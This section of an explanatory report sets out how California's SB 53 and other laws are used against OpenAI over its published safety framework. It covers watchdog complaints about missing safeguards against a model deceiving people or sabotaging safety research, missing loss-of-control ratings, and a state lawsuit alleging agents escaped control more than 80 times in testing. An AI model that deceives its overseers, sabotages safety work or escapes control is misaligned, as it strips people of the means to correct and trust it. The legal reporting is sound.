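### Using a company's safety framework against it

Critics of a private developer can cite a different law, SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking that law in 2026.

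The Midas Project's February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The complaint said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

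The September complaint was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework for legal compliance, which said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview and a full version of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and pointed to tests under its older framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the most important of the missing ratings. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would weaken the charge that it ignored its own process but would not explain why it left them out of its reports.

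Neither complaint has received a public ruling yet, and the attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that state officials decided the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold for reporting an incident. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

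On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and its foundation over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its testing was secure while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The argument resembles the Midas Project's, but it relies on different laws and concerns a different event.

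The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has been open about its investigation. No court has tested the state's allegations.

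The state wants orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines for both defendants would total only $400,000, though courts can also count each person a company misled. The orders could therefore cost OpenAI much more than the fines.

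A listing would let shareholders sue over such a gap too. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, as it expects, and describes loss of control to investors as only a possibility, shareholders could compare that warning with the incidents it admitted to the state. They could use a published safety framework in the same way, but only if it is specific. A promise to give every model a risk tier, for example, is easier to check than a promise to behave well. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California threw out a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, because the court saw the code as a statement of aspirations.

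Bonta's office says that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Section 1102.5 would protect OpenAI employees who do so with reasonable cause.
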